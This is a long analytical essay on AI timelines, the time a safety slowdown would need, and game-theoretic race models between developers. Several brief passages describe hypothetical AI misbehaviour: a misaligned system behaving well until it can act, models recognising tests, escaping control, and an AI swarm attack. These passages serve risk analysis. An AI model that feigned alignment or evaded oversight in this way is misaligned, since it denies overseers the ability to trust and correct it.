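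IFP also found that Anthropic's scores showed faster growth with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no speedup as of August. Unreleased models may explain much of this conflict. Mowshowitz argues that public models alone can reasonably suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the newer internal models make a lasting change of pace look much more likely. Outsiders will find it harder to settle such disputes from public evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research skills of public models are also getting harder to measure.

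### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

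Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts a great deal in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

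METR's assessment was their biggest single reason. They had not expected AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 so soon, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of it by November 2026. They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
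| Exponential extension of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the growing speedup per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

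The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or staff's self-reports. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates will shift together. The February date is especially uncertain because it comes from the small share of runs in which the model matched the present. A model that assigned the present a probability below 4% may be wrong about how AI research works. The forecasters looked for an error but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published in a hurry.

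They also calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In July, the same group had found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about three quarters of the scenario's pace. Both can be true because the July figure averages many measures, while the five-month figure, from November, concerns research at a single company. The five-month lead therefore doesn't mean that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule.

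Others moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months on the current path, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Redwood Research had been more cautious before METR's assessment. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%.

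### Weighing insiders against outsiders

The insiders were more accurate about the speed of research in 2026. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under 2, close to what METR found in the autumn. METR's figure isn't independent of Anthropic's, because METR worked from the company's data, but it chose its own methods and had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

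Money could bias insiders' forecasts in either direction. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But it has also promised in its safety policy to watch for "dramatic acceleration", which gives it a reason to prefer a low estimate. In August, at least, its public estimate erred on the low side. The public risk report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version acknowledged that 2 was plausible, as Brinsa reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

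Selection bias and groupthink are harder to correct for. Frontier companies probably attract people who believe in fast progress, as the safety summit did, and their employees work every day among people who agree with them. Anthropic's staff did disagree about how much of the speedup was due to AI, which is somewhat reassuring. Outsiders have their own biases. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario set in 2027, and its new forecast makes that date plausible again.

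A bigger weakness is that nearly all the good evidence comes from Anthropic, when the question is about a race between companies. METR has published no comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is typical.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the gap between 2027 and the 2050s comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to master one occupation, whereas LEAP's AGI must perform near the top of every non-physical occupation, and the panel must agree that it does. A person could expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 and AGI much later without contradiction, if they think other jobs will be harder to automate or the panel will be slow to agree.

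But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, and the forecasters also differ on how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. Yet the group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

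The dispute over Anthropic's safety threshold is mostly about definitions. The company's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version of its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. However, METR's baseline is the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress was slow for part of that period, the fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's baseline, and twice METR's baseline would be below Anthropic's threshold.

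The main factual question is whether the acceleration will compound. Suppose transformative AI is four years away at the old pace. At a constant 1.9 times that pace, it is 2.1 years away. If the pace starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year, it is 1.3 years away. Both cases fit the data up to November 2026 about equally well, and telling them apart would take several more months of measurements.

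### From dates to durations

How long a cautious programme would have to hold back depends both on when transformative AI arrives and on how much of the safety work can start now. Developers can already work on better security and tools for testing models, but some of the work has to wait for the near-final models, which was Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023.

Suppose that the leader, at full speed, could take the last step *t* months from now. The early work takes *a* months from now, and the late work takes *b* months once the leader could take that step. The required delay is then max(0, *a* − *t*) + *b*. The table uses invented values of 24 months for *a* and 12 for *b*, counting from the end of 2026.

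| Arrival at full speed | Delay needed | Period of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 24 months | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| End of 2028 | 12 months | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| End of 2030 | 12 months | End of 2030 to end of 2031 |
| End of 2045 | 12 months | End of 2045 to end of 2046 |

The earliest arrival of AGI requires the longest delay, because it leaves the least time to prepare. Later arrival shortens the delay only until the early work is done, and the late work still takes a year in 2045. This assumes that developers start the early work now. If everyone relaxes because AGI is twenty years off, the delay in 2045 will be at least as long as in 2027.

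Spreading the delay evenly over the years would be a mistake. A developer that ran at 95% of full speed from now on would reach the 2045 milestone a year late and lose a year of its lead, but the last six months of progress, when the models matter most, would take only about ten days longer. If the milestone is instead due at the end of 2027, those final months have almost begun, and slowing down now makes much more sense.

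IFP points out that AI research could be deliberately paced and still improve capabilities much faster than today. If automation would otherwise make progress eight times as fast as in 2024, a developer that held itself to half speed would still move at four times the 2024 pace, though its rivals might be moving at eight times.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, so a programme would do better to start holding back when it observes a certain capability or rate of acceleration than on a fixed date. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling of progress is one such trigger. But METR's estimates for the same company in the same month range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions, so a developer that wanted to keep going could find a defensible calculation that put it below the threshold.

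## How much time caution would need

A slow programme can hold out only if it finishes its safety work before a rival catches up. Estimates of how long that work will take range from a few months to more than a decade, and some people think no lead would be long enough. People disagree about how hard alignment is, how much of the work AI can do, and how much has to proceed at human speed.

### What the time would be spent on

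The most obvious task is to find out why current models misbehave and correct it. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. This work mainly needs researchers and compute, so AI labour could shorten it a lot. But *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck. As long as people can't trust the AI systems doing the research, they have to understand each result before anyone builds on it, and that would get harder as the systems get smarter.

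Developers also need to test training methods on smaller models before they use them on the largest ones. Calendar time matters more here, because AI can design the runs and analyse the results but can't make a run finish faster than the available chips allow. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says that developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some runs with a different architecture. He also thinks that alignment may slow training itself, much as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car.

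Hardening a company against theft takes engineers, money and some rebuilding, but unlike the other jobs, it also lengthens the lead. The work can't wait until a dangerous model exists, because thieves can steal a company's new methods and misuse them even if the company never builds such a model, as Westover points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for a slow transition includes data centres with so little bandwidth that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. AI can help find weak points, but it does less to speed up construction.

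Outside evaluation could start quickly. Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that they can judge the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks on similar terms, and Anthropic has already committed to the arrangement. Deciding what the evaluators should accept as proof is harder. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. AI may help with that research, but an evaluator who relies on AI then has to establish that the AI is trustworthy.

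Law and public debate need calendar time more than anything else. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Kokotajlo expects AI assistants to speed up social change somewhat, but the people they assist will think no faster than they do now.

As AI speeds up safety work, the parts it can't speed up come to take most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the work would take people 60 months without AI. Of those, 48 are research that AI can do, and 12 are training runs, human checking and lawmaking that it can't shorten. If AI does its share *k* times as fast, the total is 12 + 48/*k* months. That is about 17 months when *k* is 10 and still more than 12 when *k* is 100. The work could therefore be finished within a few months only if AI could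 speed up nearly all of it.

### Would slowing down in 2023 have helped?

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that until the final system exists, nobody knows exactly which algorithms it will use, which limits what anyone can test. He still expects moderate progress from work on earlier systems.

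This argument works well for studying misbehaviour and testing training methods, but poorly for security, outside evaluation and law, because work on those didn't require a highly capable model to begin.

The argument can also be reused every year. If stronger models always teach more, somebody can say in 2028 that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach much. Amodei's answer is that the failures worth studying have now appeared. But he also fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about that, the extra year or two he wants would have to begin almost immediately.

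### One or two years, or ten

Amodei's case for a year or two rests on the idea that the risk isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair when applied to the time estimate. Careful training and better inspection would surely help, but that doesn't establish whether they take two years or six.

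Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the help that AI companies hope to get from AI.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are aiming for different levels of risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% today and each year of work halves it. Two years would bring it down to 10%, a large reduction, but getting below 1% would take more than five. Different targets can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a slowdown within one country could probably make the risk very small.

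Kokotajlo gives the most detailed reasons for a long delay. He thinks a few months are not enough and that the work will probably take more than a year, because the halts and repeated training runs add up. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade would probably be too short. But if developers spent part of that decade building human-level AI researchers that really were aligned, and ran a billion of them at 100 times human speed, the AIs might plausibly finish in a few years.

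That is roughly the schedule in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where a 2029 agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. In the mid-2030s, developers pause once AI matches top human experts and use it to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten describes this stage as lasting about ten years, but the scenario's dates put it at about five.

The decade is only partly an estimate of how hard alignment is. Astral Codex Ten explains that the plan also has to finish before the agreement breaks down, before a project on hidden chips catches up, and before better technology lets small groups train dangerous models. Ten years was chosen in the hope that it would be enough time for the research and still end before any of these happened. If alignment is still unsolved at the end, the plan allows the pause to continue. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe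 at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

People who have planned for a much shorter delay don't think it is adequate either. The alignment roadmap advises a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months to spend most of it on a pause, starting when its models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, but describes AI takeover as arguably still the most likely outcome. The measures under discussion in late 2026 would gain even less time. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

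### When more waiting stops paying

Delay also does harm, because people die of diseases that safe superintelligence might cure and the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom takes these dangers into account to work out how long it is worth waiting.

In a simplified version of his model, *m* is the yearly risk of dying from other causes and *P*(*t*) is the chance that launching superintelligence at time *t* kills everyone. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)). Waiting longer raises that chance as long as *P* falls by more than *m* × (1 − *P*) per year, so whether to keep waiting depends more on how fast the risk is falling than on how large it is.

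Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, which makes *m* 2.5%. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, waiting is then worthwhile only while the risk falls by at least 2 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and uses 0.75%, based on the number of deaths worldwide, which lowers the threshold to 0.6 points. If the aim is to protect civilisation, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year, a fall of less than 0.1 points a year is enough. Carlsmith expects safety work to exceed these thresholds easily for at least a few years. He also warns against insisting on something like a formal proof before resuming, because the other risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

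Bostrom gets shorter delays partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today. Carlsmith regards this as a glaring moral omission if it is meant to settle the question. Older people should be the most impatient in Bostrom's model, but in *Full speed ahead* Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the position of Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

The other reason is that Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can finally study the real system. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then slower work once the easier problems are solved. For many settings of the model, it is best to reach the stage where researchers can study the real system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The lengths of these research phases are assumptions that nobody can measure yet. If Lifland is right, the windfall will end with much of the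 problem unsolved.

Some people worry instead that development would never restart. wolajacy (*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, 2026) argues that progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. Grace (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026) finds this hard to believe, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could do so much for them. Even if wolajacy is right about investment, the danger is smaller for a programme that slows down without stopping, because its companies still have new models to sell.

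### Learning from deployment

Another objection to delay is that developers learn about safety by putting models to use. Real users and real tasks expose failures that nobody thought to test for, so on this view developers would learn little from an extra year in the laboratory. In the interview, Rodriguez asks why OpenAI can't simply learn from the Hugging Face incident, fix the problem and carry on as before.

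Kokotajlo answers that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A misaligned system that understands its situation may behave well for as long as it needs to, and a good record in use would then be weak evidence of safety. Developers learn valuable lessons from deployment about failures that are visible and survivable, but he worries more about the hidden ones.

The objection is also a better argument for pacing than against it, because a company that limits its research but keeps selling its models gets more months of experience with each model before the next. Bostrom's windfall doesn't require a wide release either, because it comes from having the system and studying it under constraints.

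### The case that no lead is long enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the idea of a time budget for racing developers. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from the book's online material, argues that modern methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. People normally solve such problems by trial and error, but here the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. The operators at Chernobyl at least had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, whereas AI developers have no manual based on an understanding of how their systems work inside. In their view, it therefore makes no difference whether the careful developer or the careless one gets there first.

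By Carlsmith's account, they would instead use a pause to make some people more intelligent, so that those people can solve alignment. He expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, because the enhanced researchers would still be few and slow. Emulating human brains on computers might be quicker. The alignment roadmap estimates 3 to 5 years, with very low confidence, and only with powerful AI and a huge effort that might cost trillions of dollars.

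The Hugging Face incident showed that current methods fail, but a few more years of work could still help if lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten expresses the hope that AI at the level of top human experts will be similar enough to current models for today's techniques to mostly work, with strict confinement as a backup. If so, each stage gives developers practice for the next. But if a system's behaviour changes sharply once it is able to escape control, success at the earlier stages proves very little about the later ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a longer lead doesn't help.

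### What would change these estimates

The most useful measurement would be how much a year of work reduces serious misbehaviour across successive models, because each new model may bring new problems. In the earlier example, where the risk halves every year, cutting it from 40% to below 1% takes more than five years. If the risk fell by 90% every year, that would take about 19 months. A few years of consistent measurements could therefore do a lot to settle the dispute between Amodei and Lifland.

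Measured misbehaviour could also fall because models have learned to recognise tests. A stricter check is to deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether auditors can find the flaws without being told what they are. If auditors kept missing them, the estimates should rise, even if ordinary models behaved well.

Passing tests may not narrow the range of possible risks much. Bostrom imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If the risk stays constant, a system with an 80% risk almost never passes five tests in a row, but one with a 20% risk does so about a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Tests like this can identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

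The longer estimates would fall if AI systems did alignment research on open-ended problems and the results held up when people checked them. They would also fall if sceptics such as Westover accepted a safety case for a dangerous model.

| Time needed | What has to be true | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Researchers solve most of the problem soon after they get the final system | Bostrom, in his more favourable cases |
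| One to two years | Current models already show the failures that matter, and the fixes carry over to stronger ones | Amodei |
| About a decade | Developers have to halt several times, and AI researchers need years to finish the work once people can trust them | AI Futures Project |
| Indefinite | Present methods can't produce superintelligence that people control | *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* |

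## Why competition pushes developers to cut safety

A developer may agree that alignment needs another year of work and still go ahead without it, because it expects someone less careful to build transformative AI first if it waits. Several researchers have modelled this pressure formally. Their models are crude, but they show what the pressure depends on.

### A race in which safety costs speed

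The best-known model, which is also one of the simplest, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the losers were.

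A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and when it is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

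- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *se*. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting *se*/µ equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weaker teams take more risk.
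- If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader wins with *s* = Δ/*e*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That stops being worthwhile when *s* − Δ equals *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win.

In each case *s* can't exceed 1. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster:

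| What teams know | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*^*n* / ((*n*+1)µ^*n*) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) + (µ−*e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n*+1)µ^*n*) |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and µ and *e* are both 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team wins, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.4 and 0.25, and the stronger team still wins, but the risk is 60%. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability, 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

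That last case is a version of the time budget, with the lead measured in capability instead of months. At maximum enmity, the leader can spend no more than its lead on safety. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can spend twice its lead, because the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly. The risk in the example then drops from 70% to 40%.

### Enmity, numbers, skill and information

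The next table gives the average risk when µ is 1.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a greater role for skill, which µ measures. If µ rises from 1 to 4, the risk with two fully hostile teams falls to zero when neither knows any team's capability, to 8% when each knows only its own, and to 23% when each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends largely on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where skimping on safety gains little.

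Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model's strangest result is that teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. This roughly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's companies can compare their models on public benchmarks, which is much closer to full information. But the result covers only knowledge of capability, so it isn't an argument against every kind of transparency. In the model, a team can't observe how careful its rivals are, or promise to be careful if they are too. Making those two things possible is the main reason for wanting outside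 evaluators.

The model simplifies in many other ways. It assumes that each team makes a single choice, knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, and gains nothing from coming second. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some precautions save time by preventing failed training runs. So the percentages aren't forecasts, and only the directions of the effects are worth taking seriously.

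A newer model gives some support to the earlier result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the AI that arrives is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, each prefers to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them and they would all be better off if nobody reached it.

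### When the one behind takes the risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, finds that a close race can also be safer, because the states in its model can wait.

In the model, two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. A more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike. Deploying the most capable version a state can build carries a risk δ₀ of disaster. The version one level below, which the state understands better, carries a smaller risk δ₁. At level 3 a state has mastered the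 technology and can deploy it safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. The outcome depends on *e* multiplied by *p*, where *p* is the chance that deploying a level-1 version settles the race.

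| Value of *e* × *p* | What the states do | Riskier position |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | Both wait until the technology is safe | Neither |
| Between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold | The laggard waits, and the leader deploys its cautious version or nothing | Tie |
| Above that threshold | The laggard deploys the best it has, and the leader deploys its cautious or its riskiest version | Gap |

This pattern holds when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The laggard gambles when it is strongly averse to losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give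 up, which is often the safest situation.

Trying to protect a cautious programme by holding a rival back, for example by denying it chips, could therefore make things worse if the rival were left hostile and behind but still able to win by gambling. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps. They think reducing enmity may be better, and in their model doing so never increases the risk.

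They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with *e* = 0.3, the states avoid their riskiest versions when δ₀ is above about 20%, but deploy them at every stage when it is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk, because the states would stop holding back. Further improvements would then lower it. With more enmity, the states are more willing to use their riskiest versions anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger.

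These are best cases, because the model often has several equilibria and Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is largest when each state will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people in a race behave as these models assume. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company that chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

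In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each further one. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

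Under these rules, a player benefits from being slightly less careful than their opponent. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is set at 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk, so it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it wasn't. They also had participants choose between gambles to measure their appetite for risk, but this measure didn't predict how they played.

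The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis. Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the effect is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant without adjusting for how each person played the first round. In a simpler regression that leaves out the combination of choices the two players had just made, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

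The opponent's influence looks stronger. In the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe in the next round. Even here, the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives an effect that is less than half as large as the comparable estimate and narrowly misses statistical significance.

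The experiment also differs greatly from a race between companies or states. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everybody. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The participants were also strangers playing for £2, who have little in common with a board of directors. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy an opponent's recklessness, and weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

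### Does it have to be a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research institute RAND, describes it this way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view as follows. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

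| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They then change three of the payoffs. The payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes catastrophes more likely. The catastrophes they count include loss of control, misuse of an AI that works as intended, and a war to stop a rival from getting such an AI. Racing also undermines safety research even if nobody deliberately cuts corners. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

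The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the first to reach AGI may not gain decisive power over the others. The leader might need to be many steps ahead to do so, and rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. The payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation makes AI safer and eases military tension.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
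| **Hold back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A developer still does best by racing if its rival races, but it now does best by holding back if its rival does too.

The main question is whether a side would race if it knew the other was holding back, and the answer depends mostly on how dangerous it is to win. The reduction for mutual racing doesn't affect it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, makes this explicit. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, *W* the value of winning safely and *D* the harm if control is lost. If the outcome where nobody builds the AI is worth 0, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times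 as bad as winning safely is good, the threshold is 10%.

The next table shows one side's payoffs with *W* = 1, *D* = 9, a payoff of -1 for losing to a rival that keeps control, and an even chance of winning if both race.

| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Hold back alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If developers' estimate of the danger of winning rises from 5% to 20%, with everything else unchanged, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

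A stag hunt can still end in a race. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). That is 44% when *q* is 20%, but 90% when *q* is 11%. When *q* is barely high enough to make the game a stag hunt, each side needs to be almost certain that the other will hold back.

The harm of losing also matters. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country months behind might never catch up, and that any agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. The post correctly points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so Aschenbrenner's fear doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does make cooperation harder, because if losing is three times as bad, the confidence needed at *q* = 20% rises from 44% to 62%.

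Each side also acts on its own estimate of *q*, so one optimist is enough to start a race. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may also value winning far more highly. If *W* is as large as *D*, the threshold is 50%. The post claims that the leaders' stated worries already make this a stag hunt for them, which seems too confident.

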